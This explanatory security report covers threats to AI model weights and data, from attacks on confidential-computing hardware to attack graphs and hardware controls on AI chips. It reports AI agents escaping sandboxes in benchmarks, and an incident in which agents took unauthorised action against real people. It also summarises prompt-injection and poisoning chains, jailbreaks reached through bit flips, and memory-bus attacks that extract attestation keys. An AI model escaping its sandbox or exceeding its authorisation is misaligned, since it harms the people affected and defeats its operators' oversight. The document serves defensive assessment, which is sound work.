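The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With it, the researchers could sign any TDX or SGX report, including reports for software running with no protection.

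The researchers got past the GPU's attestation without breaking it separately, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. A notebook server and a language-model front end then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers' explanation that GPU attestation depends on the confidential virtual machine. In the loading process above, a key service that relied on these reports would send the attacker the key for the weights.

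AMD's newest processors have an option called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory even in encrypted form. It doesn't hide the data that crosses the wires between the processor and memory, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine with the option on.

Two related attacks became public shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap also monitored memory traffic and extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, but it worked only on older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, also limited to DDR4, altered the traffic by redirecting memory addresses, which let the attacker read and change SGX-protected memory.

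DDR5 blocks the trick that Battering RAM used, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) found another way to alter memory traffic. Its interposer makes the memory module discard a write without alerting the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because the processor checks that memory is encrypted but not that it is current.

On Intel TDX, they used this to keep the firmware from clearing a new page table, so entries they had prepared stayed in it. They could then change the measurement of their own virtual machine to match that of an approved one, so a virtual machine with a backdoor passed attestation. In TDX's default mode, they could also switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore everything afterwards, without changing the victim's attestation. A stronger optional mode prevents the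 attack on other people's virtual machines, but not the forged measurement.

An attacker can install the DDRop interposer in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack through software. The $159 covers parts but not labour or research. However, the researchers have published the board designs and firmware, so later attackers can skip much of that work.

### Attacks through software alone

Some recent attacks need no access to the hardware. *Mior* (2026) targets AMD's SEV-SNP as the server starts. A small security processor normally fills in a table of who owns each page of memory. The attackers redirected part of this process to a graphics card's memory, so part of the real table was never set up, but the server still started without errors.

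The hypervisor could then turn on debugging for a protected virtual machine, and read and change its memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), this worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers could also give a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. They tested one Zen 5 processor and think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable.

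Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), plus a device such as a graphics card. A cloud provider controls both the hypervisor and the BIOS, and its AI servers already contain graphics cards.

The Skyfall attack, published the same week, requires only control of the hypervisor. It reads data left in the processor's cache when a virtual machine fails to start. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but they had changed the test machine's kernel to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to advance the virtual machine step by step.

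AMD treats both as flaws it should fix. It lists updates dated 12 August 2026, but it planned to give server makers the complete firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, so many servers probably still lack the fixes. Customers get the update from the server's maker, so an assessor should ask which BIOS version the server under assessment has.

AMD ties a chip's attestation key to its firmware version so that a server with old firmware can't pass as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors, that extracts the secret from which the chip derives these keys. An attacker with that secret could make an outdated server appear fully patched.

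Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can also bypass a sound TEE by diverting the connection, so that the client checks a genuine TEE but encrypts its data for a different machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

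Vendors don't promise to stop every software attack either. TDXRay is a set of techniques that let the host of an Intel server track which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses. In its security notice *TDXRay*, AMD classifies these techniques as known side channels that its SEV-SNP technology doesn't cover.

### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel says in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigation. AMD had stated this limit before the attack, in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

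The vendors' position makes sense if the server is in a well-guarded data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the company Ritual, describes the armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical controls at Google's. An attacker would have to get equipment past all of these, install it on a working server and get the data out. Anyone who helped might report it. A cloud provider also has a lot to lose if customers learn that it spied on them.

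This argument works for burglars, but not for the machine's owner, who employs the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician could install an interposer, someone could plant one before delivery, or a government could compel access.

Guards also can't prevent an attack that happens in another building. An attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to sign attestations for any other machine. Customers can't detect this from the attestation. According to the Ritual engineer, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone who runs it on their own TDX server gets an attestation that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. One stolen key can therefore affect customers who have never used the machine it came from.

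As the critics argue, attestation alone doesn't justify trusting a server with the weights. But confidential computing gives considerable protection to a customer who knows by other means that the server is in a particular data centre and who mainly fears hackers or rogue administrators. Such attackers need either an unpatched flaw or someone with physical access to the rack. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, similarly aims only to make attacks by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable" option.

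### Proving where a machine is

After TEE.fail, several services began to require proof that a server was in a trusted place. One method is to accept only listed processors whose location someone has checked. Another is for the operator to sign a statement that it controls the machine. The Ritual engineer compares what was available at the time of the post:

| Arrangement | Who vouches for the location | Main weakness |
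|---|---|---|
| Azure confidential virtual machines | Microsoft | Customers can't confirm that the published code is what runs underneath |
| AWS Nitro | Amazon | No protection from an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Google confidential virtual machines | Nobody; Google was working on it | Looks the same as a server elsewhere |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | Any operator willing to sign | Tools not yet released; no AMD equivalent |
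| Proof of Cloud | People who inspect the hardware | Someone has to check each processor |

Intel's scheme ties the operator's signature to an identifier on the processor. Resetting the processor creates a new identifier, so the old signature no longer applies. This would help an operator recover after a suspected theft of keys. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a research paper, proposes a cryptographic check for when the hypervisor may be hostile, but the project of the same name hadn't deployed it when the engineer compared these options.

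All of these methods again require some trust in the operator. One reader of the post asked whether it simply meant that TEEs don't work and people should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer answered that current TEEs fail when the attacker has the machine, and that a large provider's data centre keeps most attackers from getting it. That is reasonable, but it means these checks don't protect a customer who suspects the provider itself.

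Proof of location also doesn't show whether someone tampered with the server before it arrived. A buyer can reduce this risk by recording serial numbers, using tamper-evident packaging and comparing the boards with a known good one. Inspectors should also look for an interposer between the processor and the memory modules.

Apple built similar checks into Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple wrote in 2024 that it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, then inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple certifies the server's keys only after these checks. A user's device sends requests only to certified servers whose software appears in a public log, so outside researchers can examine that software.

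Apple also sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address, so someone who had compromised one server would find it hard to direct a particular person's requests to it. These measures make an attack by a technician or supplier much harder. They protect less against Apple itself, which designs the chips, owns the servers and issues the certificates. The public log would still make it risky for Apple to change the software secretly.

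### What to ask about a vendor's claim

- Which attackers does the claim exclude? "The operator can't see your data" may cover an administrator who controls the hypervisor but not one who can change the BIOS, or a technician who can open the server. Ask about each of them separately, and whether the claim covers prompts, weights or both.
- Whose keys does the customer have to trust? The answer should name the processor maker, the GPU maker, the service that checks their reports and the key service. Ask who can edit the key service's rules. If the cloud provider can, the provider can probably obtain the weights.
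- How would the vendor learn that an attestation key had leaked, and how soon would its systems reject it? A thief who extracts a key from their own server leaves no trace on anyone else's, so the vendor may not find out for a long time. Ask for a demonstration in which the key service rejects outdated firmware, a withdrawn software version and a virtual machine in debug mode.
- Who holds the building, and how can the customer verify it? Ask for the operator's signed statement or the list of approved processors. Then, with the vendor's permission, run the same software on a similar server from another provider and try to pass the vendor's check. If the server passes, the check doesn't establish who has physical access.

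## How an attacker moves from one tier to another

An attacker can reach tiers beyond the one they start in. A customer who exploits a flaw in the inference server may gain control of that server, and may then be able to measure its hardware. An assessment based only on each party's current access will miss this possibility.

### Drawing the access graph

Researchers have long used attack graphs to work out how an intruder could combine several flaws in an office network. Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, explain the method for NIST. It also works for access tiers:

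1. Write down each kind of access as a node, and name the machine. "Root on the inference server" and "root on the document database" are separate nodes, though both are privileged software access.
2. Draw an arrow for each attack that turns one kind of access into another. Beside it, write its preconditions, meaning everything that must be true for the attack to work.
3. Mark the nodes where the attacker starts.
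4. Follow every arrow that leaves a marked node and whose preconditions hold, and mark the node it leads to. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark.

A small graph might have three nodes: "can send prompts to the API", "controls the inference server" and "can read the server's hardware counters". The arrow from the first to the second is a flaw in the serving software, which an attacker can use only if the operator hasn't patched it and customers' requests can reach it. The arrow from the second to the third requires only that the hardware let an administrator turn on the counters. If all these conditions hold, an API customer can reach all three nodes. If the operator patches the flaw, the customer stays at the first node, but a cloud administrator still starts at the second.

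Attackers can also move between tiers in the other direction. Lin and colleagues showed that a tenant with digital hardware access may become root through GPU memory faults.

Some attacks need two kinds of access at once. For example, the Prime+Probe attack by Weiss and colleagues needed code on the victim's processor core and the ability to send prompts to the same server. *SPEAR* (2025), a tool for analysing network configurations, draws such an attack as a single arrow with several starting points. The assessor should follow the arrow only when all its starting points are marked.

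The method assumes that attackers never lose access they have gained. This is pessimistic, since defenders sometimes remove intruders, but it keeps the analysis manageable. Marking nodes doesn't require listing the separate paths through a network, whose number can grow exponentially with the network's size.

For larger systems, a program called MulVAL builds the graph from machine settings and lists of known flaws. *ATAG* (2025) extends it to applications in which several AI agents work together. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) describes a tool that draws arrows based on the requests services actually send each other. These arrows show normal use accurately, but an attacker can also use connections that the firewall allows and no service has used yet.

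### Combining attacks from different layers

Many attacks on models look impractical because they require something the attacker is unlikely to have. In their 2024 survey, Banerjee and colleagues describe cases in which the attacker gets it through a second attack.

One is model copying, where a timing attack on shared hardware can reveal the model's layer structure. The attacker then trains several copies of that design on the model's answers and keeps the best. According to the survey, one copy should match the original's accuracy, but the survey reports no experiment that did this from start to finish. For large language models, the recovered structure may not matter much, since the distillation campaigns of 2026 apparently worked without it. The case is still useful for drawing graphs because it shows that a node can also represent information. Some attacks require knowledge of the model's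 structure, even though that knowledge is not a kind of access.

The other case starts from ConfusedPilot, an attack that plants false documents in the database a model retrieves information from. It assumes the attacker has permission to add documents, which in a company with careful administrators means the attacker is an insider. But a flaw in LangChain, a framework for building AI applications, let an outsider insert documents by sending a request that ran as a database command. While that flaw existed, an assessor would have been wrong to rule out the poisoning attack on the grounds that only staff could write to the database.

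Some combinations of access only make an attack more likely to work. For instance, a malicious package could signal when each layer starts, which would make a neighbour's timing measurements less noisy.

To look for combinations systematically, Banerjee and colleagues give *Cascade* a description of the AI system, the attacker's goal and the attacker's starting access. It draws on a collection that includes about 100 papers on attacks against models and 100 known software flaws, as well as hardware attacks. A language model helps with the search, which has three steps:

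1. Put together a sequence of attack types that could reach the goal, such as "disable a filter, then send a harmful prompt".
2. Choose particular attacks of those types that fit the system's components.
3. Try the sequence on the system, and revise it until it works or time runs out.

If no attack fits the attacker's starting access, *Cascade* can look for one that raises that access. In the main demonstration, the attacker uses a software flaw and a memory fault to bypass the components protecting a model, so that a jailbreak can reach it.

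Banerjee and colleagues give this attack a success rate of 57–77%, depending on the variant. They calculated that rate by multiplying three probabilities: the chance of flipping a bit, the chance of then getting past the filter, and the chance that the jailbreak works. They took the first from other studies and measured the other two themselves, but they didn't measure the overall rate by running the whole attack repeatedly on one live system. For one variant, the calculation is 0.973 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.65.

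The borrowed numbers don't fit well. The 97.3% comes from Phoenix, a Rowhammer attack on DDR5 memory. According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, the Phoenix researchers took over a desktop computer, whereas *Cascade* assumes a shared cloud server. The alternative figure, 99.3%, comes from *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), in which Li, Meng and colleagues planted a backdoor in image models by flipping one bit. Their results near 99.3% are the share of images with the attacker's trigger that the altered model misclassified. They measure how well the backdoor works after a successful flip, not how often a flip succeeds.

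The calculation also leaves out two steps, landing on the victim's machine and disabling the first protective component, so it treats both as certain. If the attacker's chance of sharing a machine were only 18%, as in the earlier example of 100 rentals, the 65% figure would fall to about 12%. *Cascade* is good evidence that such combinations are worth looking for, but not of how often they succeed.

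### Working out the odds of a chain

Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The chance that all three work is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

Each number has to be the chance that the step works once the earlier ones have. Now suppose there is a second, independent route with a 0.15 chance. The attacker fails only if both routes fail, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.15) = 0.23

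Simply adding 0.09 and 0.15 gives 0.24, which is slightly too high because it counts the cases where both routes work twice.

The arithmetic is easy, but good inputs are hard to find. Singhal and Ou derive theirs from CVSS, which at the time rated the complexity of an attack as high, medium or low. They convert these ratings to probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. If an attacker has a 0.2 chance of compromising a web server, and then a 0.6 chance of compromising the database behind it, the overall chance of compromising the database is 0.12. Such numbers can help rank routes, but they aren't forecasts, because they don't come from counting real attacks.

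Shared causes can make the answer wrong in either direction. If an attacker needs two machines to be unpatched, and each is unpatched half the time, multiplying gives 0.25. But if the same team patches both machines or neither, the true chance is 0.5. With alternative routes, the error goes the other way. Suppose the routes with chances of 0.09 and 0.15 both depend on the same flaw, which has a 0.2 chance of being open. The remaining steps then have chances of 0.45 and 0.75, and the total is

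0.2 × (1 − 0.55 × 0.25) = 0.17

However many more routes through that flaw the attacker finds, the total can't exceed 0.2.

How an attacker completes one step can also affect how hard the next one is. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) treats a step as harder if it follows an attack that depended on rare timing than if the attacker already has a stable foothold.

Attackers can also try again. Ten independent attempts at the three-step chain give a 61% chance of at least one success. If the attacker keeps their progress and repeats only the last step ten times, the chance is 40%, because the first two steps still get only one try. Retrying doesn't help if a step failed for a lasting reason, such as a patch.

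Detection makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed. If each failed attempt at the whole chain has a 20% chance of getting the attacker locked out for good, the chance of succeeding within ten attempts falls from 61% to 32%. An alarm on one route may also lead the operator to close the others, so the routes are no longer independent.

Where possible, it is better to measure a whole chain than to multiply guesses for each step. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this by running AI agents on simulated company networks. AISI estimates that a 32-step attack on one network of about 20 machines would take a human expert around 20 hours. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent, a 95% chance of success at each would give only a 19% chance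 of completing the attack. Reaching 60% would take about 98.4% per step, so a small error in the per-step guess becomes a large one over 32 steps. Multiplication also ignores an agent's ability to notice a failed step and try something else.

The simulated networks had no active defences, and the agents started with access to them, so the 60% doesn't apply to a well-defended company. But repeated attempts are getting cheaper, and AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents got further with more computing power, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

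### Services that give customers a higher tier

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need the first arrow, because the service gives customers more than remote access.

A hosted notebook is a web page where customers write programs that run on the provider's computers, so its users can run code as soon as they log in. If the notebook includes part of a shared GPU, they have digital hardware access, even through a browser.

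Custom model uploads can also let an attacker move from one tier to another. A provider that serves customers' own models has to open files from strangers, and those files may contain malicious code. Banerjee and colleagues attached a malicious package to a model on Hugging Face, and the package sent users' prompts to an outside server. To reduce this risk, the provider can restrict uploads to formats that hold only data and load each customer's model in a separate virtual machine.

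A remote management controller is a small computer inside a server, usually with its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server, view its screen or start a different operating system, even when the main operating system is off. Someone with the controller's password can remotely do much of what a person at the keyboard could, but can't attach a probe to the hardware. Having that password counts as privileged software access. Assessors may overlook the controller because its accounts don't appear in the server's list of users.

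AI agents are now probably the most common case. Many assistants write and run programs to answer a question, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator grants code execution by design, so security depends on whether the code can escape. The customer or someone using prompt injection might direct the agent to escape, or the agent may try without being told to.

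Marchand and colleagues gave models a command line inside deliberately flawed containers and told them to escape, in 18 tasks across five levels of difficulty. Leading models usually succeeded at the two easiest levels, where the flaws were careless settings, such as giving the container far more rights than it needed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the third level and never at the fourth or fifth. Many attempts cost about a dollar. Within two months of the paper's first release, Claude Mythos Preview had essentially mastered the whole test, with a much larger computing budget.

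Every task contained a known flaw, and nobody was watching for intruders, so the results don't show that these models can escape from a well-maintained sandbox. The tests also left out attacks on hypervisors and hardware. Large providers often use stronger isolation than ordinary containers, but many open-source agents and developers' tools don't.

While building the tests, the researchers found four unintended escape routes. Models used two of them by logging in with default credentials. Specialists can miss routes even in a system they designed to study escapes, so an assessor should expect a hand-drawn graph to be incomplete. AI models can help find the gaps. AISI spent two weeks using them to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own platform, and found and fixed several.

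### Which arrow to cut

The most obvious flaw is not always the best one to fix. In an example from Singhal and Ou, an attacker can reach a company's database through its web server or through employees' computers. The database, the web server and the computers each have a known flaw.

| Change | Estimated chance of losing the database |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Patch the web server | 43% |
| Patch the employees' computers | 12% |
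| Block those computers from reaching the database | 12% |
| Patch the database | 0% |

Patching the web server hardly helps, because the easier route remains open. Patching the database removes the known risk to it but requires taking it offline for a while. A single firewall rule blocking employees' direct connection achieves most of the benefit, if they can do without that connection.

The cut also has to come before the attacker reaches the asset. In the three-node example, Banerjee and colleagues would block the last arrow by permanently disabling the counters in hardware, so that even root can't turn them on. That protects other tenants, but not the weights on a server the attacker already controls. Patching the flaw quickly, or using a gateway that passes on only the requests customers need, blocks the first arrow and protects both the tenants and the weights.

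For a service whose agents run code, the easiest paths to block are usually those leading out of the sandbox. The operator can run sandboxes on machines that hold no weights and no other customers' data, keep passwords and keys out of them, and block their connections to the internal network. This takes some spare machines and a few firewall rules. An attacker who escapes the container then controls a machine with little worth stealing, and can't use side channels or memory faults against a model that runs on other hardware.

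Outbound internet access needs a limit too. In July 2026, AISI was testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters turned off when its staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Restricting agents to a list of permitted addresses makes such action much harder, but it also makes the agents less useful for open-ended web research.

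An assessor can check these cuts by having a harmless program in the sandbox try to contact the inference server, the management controllers and an outside address that isn't on the list. All three attempts should fail, and the security team should be able to say when they happened.

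## Worked assessments of four deployments

The four deployments differ mainly in who has physical possession of the machine. Each assessment covers, in order, the asset, the attackers and their tiers, the cheapest feasible attack, the controls, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The companies, prices and staff numbers are invented.

### A developer serving its own model from its own data centre

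A company has trained a one-terabyte language model and serves it from a building it owns. Its main worry is that someone will copy the weights, which are its main asset. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to get a valuable model out. The company's security therefore depends on its least protected copy.

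| Party | Tier | Cheapest route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Remote software access | Exploit a flaw in the serving software, or settle for an imitation trained on the answers |
| Customer whose agent runs code | Digital hardware access, if the sandbox is on the model's machine | Escape from the sandbox |
| Administrator | Privileged software access | Copy the file |
| Technician | Physical hardware access | Carry out a disk |

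The easiest attack is for an administrator to copy the weights. This takes no exploit or equipment, and over a fast connection the transfer finishes within minutes. Company policy allows four people to handle the weights. The assessor asks for every account that can open the weights file or become root on a machine that has loaded it, and receives a list of 31 accounts, including one used by a backup program and those of two people who have left the company.

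The company should start by removing most of those accounts. It should then add an outbound traffic limit that a different team administers, a separate key service, and two-person approval for exports. It should also move agents' sandboxes to machines that hold no weights. Radio shielding can wait. The board asked for it after reading that an antenna can pick up a graphics card's signals through glass, but that attack isn't yet practical.

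To test the controls, the assessor has an administrator try to send out a one-terabyte dummy file without warning the security team. The first attempt runs at full speed because the bandwidth limit covers the inference servers but not the backup server. After the company fixes this, the transfer slows to 1 Mbit/s and someone phones the administrator within the hour, which is much better evidence that the controls work than the policy was.

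Two administrators acting together could still take the model, and a patient state group could wait for the slow transfer to finish. The company shouldn't claim more than RAND's SL3, which isn't meant to stop states. That level is probably acceptable if the worst outcome is a lost commercial lead, but not if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### A private model on rented, shared GPUs

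A firm that makes software for lawyers runs its model on a rented RTX A6000, which is time-shared with other customers' containers. The base model is free to download, but the firm needs to protect its clients' contracts, which pass through the model all day, and a one-gigabyte adapter that took a year to develop.

The other customers sharing the card have digital hardware access. The provider's administrators and anyone who steals the password to the firm's cloud account have privileged software access. The firm's own users have remote software access.

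A stolen password is probably the easiest way in, since it works from anywhere and takes no technical skill beyond writing a convincing email. An attack by another tenant on the same GPU is the next easiest. If the provider hasn't patched the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, that tenant can become root on the host. If the toolkit is patched but ECC is off, the tenant can take over the GPU's memory by flipping bits.

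The neighbour must first land on a machine the firm uses. If the firm uses 2 of the provider's 400 machines and placement is random, 100 rentals give a 39% chance of doing so and cost $50 at 50 cents each. An attacker who doesn't mind whose contracts they read doesn't need to land on a particular firm's machine.

The firm should therefore protect its cloud account with a hardware security key before getting a better GPU. After that, it should rent a whole GPU in its own virtual machine, with ECC and the IOMMU enabled in case a malicious package gets in.

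With these measures, the provider's administrators can still read everything. Keeping them out requires confidential computing, which needs a newer GPU such as the H100. That protection also needs maintenance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technology.

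The firm can check some of this itself. NVIDIA's status tool shows whether ECC is on, and the firm's key service should refuse to release the adapter's key to a virtual machine in debug mode. For the rest, the firm needs the provider's placement records and the toolkit and BIOS versions on its actual host, which a general security certificate doesn't provide.

Someone at the cloud provider who can open the server remains a risk. Most law firms can accept that risk, but a firm whose client is suing the provider should run the model on its own machine.

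### Closed weights in a customer's robot

A manufacturer has sold 500 warehouse robots that all run the same closed three-gigabyte model. The asset to protect depends on who is doing the assessment. The manufacturer wants to keep the weights secret, while the warehouse wants robots that don't run into people.

Any customer could attack the weights, with physical access to the hardware and no deadline. A competitor who buys one robot could also attack them, as could a repair firm that has it for a week. The threat to safety comes instead from someone who puts misleading text where the robot's camera will read it, or from a supplier whose update contains an altered model.

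The cheapest way to steal the model is to buy a robot, take out its storage and copy the model file. If the storage is encrypted, the thief has to copy the model while the robot is using it, perhaps through a debug port, but only needs to succeed once.

The manufacturer should encrypt the storage, close the ports and use secure boot. Microsoft recommends checking provenance as well as attestation before a robot gets its decryption key. Provenance is a signed record of where the model file and other components came from and how they were built. Both checks are needed because approved software can load a poisoned model, and a genuine model can run on a compromised machine.

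Neither check stops a genuine model from making a bad decision after reading a misleading sign. Microsoft therefore recommends a mediator, an ordinary program outside the model that permits only listed actions within fixed limits. If the model commands a speed of three metres per second near a person, the mediator allows only half a metre per second. Some permitted actions will still be dangerous in the wrong place, so Microsoft wants independent approval or a physical interlock for any that could do serious harm.

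The assessor buys two robots through a dealer, then installs altered software with the genuine model on one and genuine software with an altered model on the other. Neither should receive a key. Next, the assessor disconnects an unaltered robot to see whether its access ends when its lease does, and shows it a sign with an instruction to speed up.

A laboratory with several robots and a few months will probably extract the weights anyway, perhaps with a voltage fault like the one used to break into Tesla's Autopilot computer. The manufacturer should plan for this by estimating how long the model will stay ahead of competitors' models and by keeping on its own server anything that must stay secret.

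### AI chips whose owner has agreed to limits

A government might agree not to train AI models above a certain size, or a company might buy chips on the condition that they stay in one country. The other side wants the hardware to enforce the promise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. A chip could require a licence that expires unless an authority renews it, limit how many other chips it connects to, or prove where it is.

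Location checks are the closest to becoming law. The US Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in mid-November the act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips.

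One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signed message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The check depends on the chip's key staying secret, because someone who extracts the key could put it in a computer in a permitted country and have that computer reply instead.

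The asset is the limit itself, and the attacker is the owner. All such owners have physical hardware access, so the access tier doesn't tell them apart. Ansari grades them by resources instead:

| Owner | Realistic attacks | What the hardware has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Exploit weak firmware or licence checks, disguise the work | Cost more to evade than to obey |
| Well-funded non-state group | Measure emissions to extract keys, disturb the voltage during a licence check | Cost more to evade than to obey |
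| State | Edit circuits with an ion beam, probe opened chips, plant a backdoor during manufacture | Show evidence of the attack afterwards |

Ansari argues that even a state couldn't afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor is the more serious threat, because one change to the design can reach a whole production run.

#### One effort for every chip, or one for each

Which attack is easiest therefore depends on whether the owner has to repeat it for every chip. Suppose each chip needs firmware to run, and opening the chip's case destroys the key that decrypts the firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that the owner would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock every chip, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

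In this invented example, a state has 10,000 limited chips. Using them freely would be worth $20,000 per chip, or $200 million in total. The state can open each chip's case without breaking the chip, which takes a $2 million laboratory and $5,000 per chip, for a total of $52 million. Or it can spend $40 million to obtain the firmware and $50 per chip to install it, for a total of $40.5 million.

The defender is considering two controls. The first is a stronger case around each chip, which would add $20,000 to an attacker's cost of opening it. The second is to encrypt the firmware differently for each chip and never store a common version, so that a copy leaked from one chip would be useless on the others.

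| Controls | Opening every chip | Leaked firmware | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $52 million | $40.5 million | $40.5 million |
| Stronger case | $252 million | $40.5 million | $40.5 million |
| Separate encryption | $52 million | Doesn't work | $52 million |
| Both | $252 million | Doesn't work | $252 million |

A stronger enclosure is a waste of money as long as one leak can unlock everything, so separate encryption comes first. Once that encryption makes a leak useless, the stronger enclosure becomes the priority. It adds $200 million to the cost of the cheapest attack, which then exceeds the value of using the chips freely.

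If the state wants to steal a $100 million model, it needs to open only one of the chips. That costs about $2 million, with or without the stronger case. This cost is too small to deter the theft, although it deters an owner who needs to open thousands of chips.

According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), breaking rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, but a few would be enough to break rules on deploying or fine-tuning a model.

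#### Evidence of tampering instead of proof against it

The best-known proposal for enforcing such limits is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip and a second processor that checks everything that goes in and out. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases its keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

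The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* aimed for a design that would withstand tampering even by states. A year later, Petrie and Aarne wrote more cautiously that states can likely defeat the best current enclosures and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. The example above assumes that cost is $5,000, and nobody can yet do the calculation with real numbers.

Ansari answers that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material, but its seals, cameras and inspections would probably reveal the diversion. The same approach could work for chips if opening one left a mark that an inspector could find.

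Suppose inspectors pick 50 of the 10,000 chips at random. If the owner has tampered with 1,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^50 = 99.5%

Even if inspectors recognise only half of the tampered chips they examine, they have a 92% chance of catching the owner. But if the owner has tampered with only five chips, the chance that the sample includes one is about 2.5%. Inspecting chips for tampering is therefore a good control against a large secret training run but a poor one against a little illicit fine-tuning. Inspectors also have to check which firmware is running, since a chip unlocked with leaked firmware may have an intact seal.

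The selection has to be unpredictable, or the owner can prepare. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories". An audit the owner knows about months ahead would find much less.

Petrie and Aarne see a more basic limit, which is that evidence of tampering deters only an owner who wants to appear honest. A state that openly leaves the agreement doesn't care about broken seals, and it can put thousands of engineers to work on the chips. Only hardware that disables itself would hold such a state to the agreement, which brings back the problem of building an enclosure that states can't defeat.

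Sealed enclosures are also awkward to run. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the barrier. Chips fail often. Petrie and Aarne cite a 54-day training run at Meta with 466 interruptions, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. The operator would have to either seal in spare chips or let technicians open the enclosures, which gives cover for tampering.

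#### What RAND's researchers object to

There is little evidence that such controls work, because most of them don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues judge their prospects by the security features already built into chips, whose record they call mixed at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and security often reduces the performance that sells chips.

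Two of the objections would remain even with better engineering. Each side in an agreement may distrust the companies that design and make the other's chips. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so a serious one could require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

They see more promise in separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, such as taps on the network cables and power meters. Both sides could inspect a simple device more easily than an AI chip, and could install it alongside chips already in use. However, an outside device has to infer what the chips are doing, while a check on the chip can observe it directly. Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get around both kinds of check until research makes substantial progress, though they allow that existing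 on-chip features may turn out to be secure enough. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

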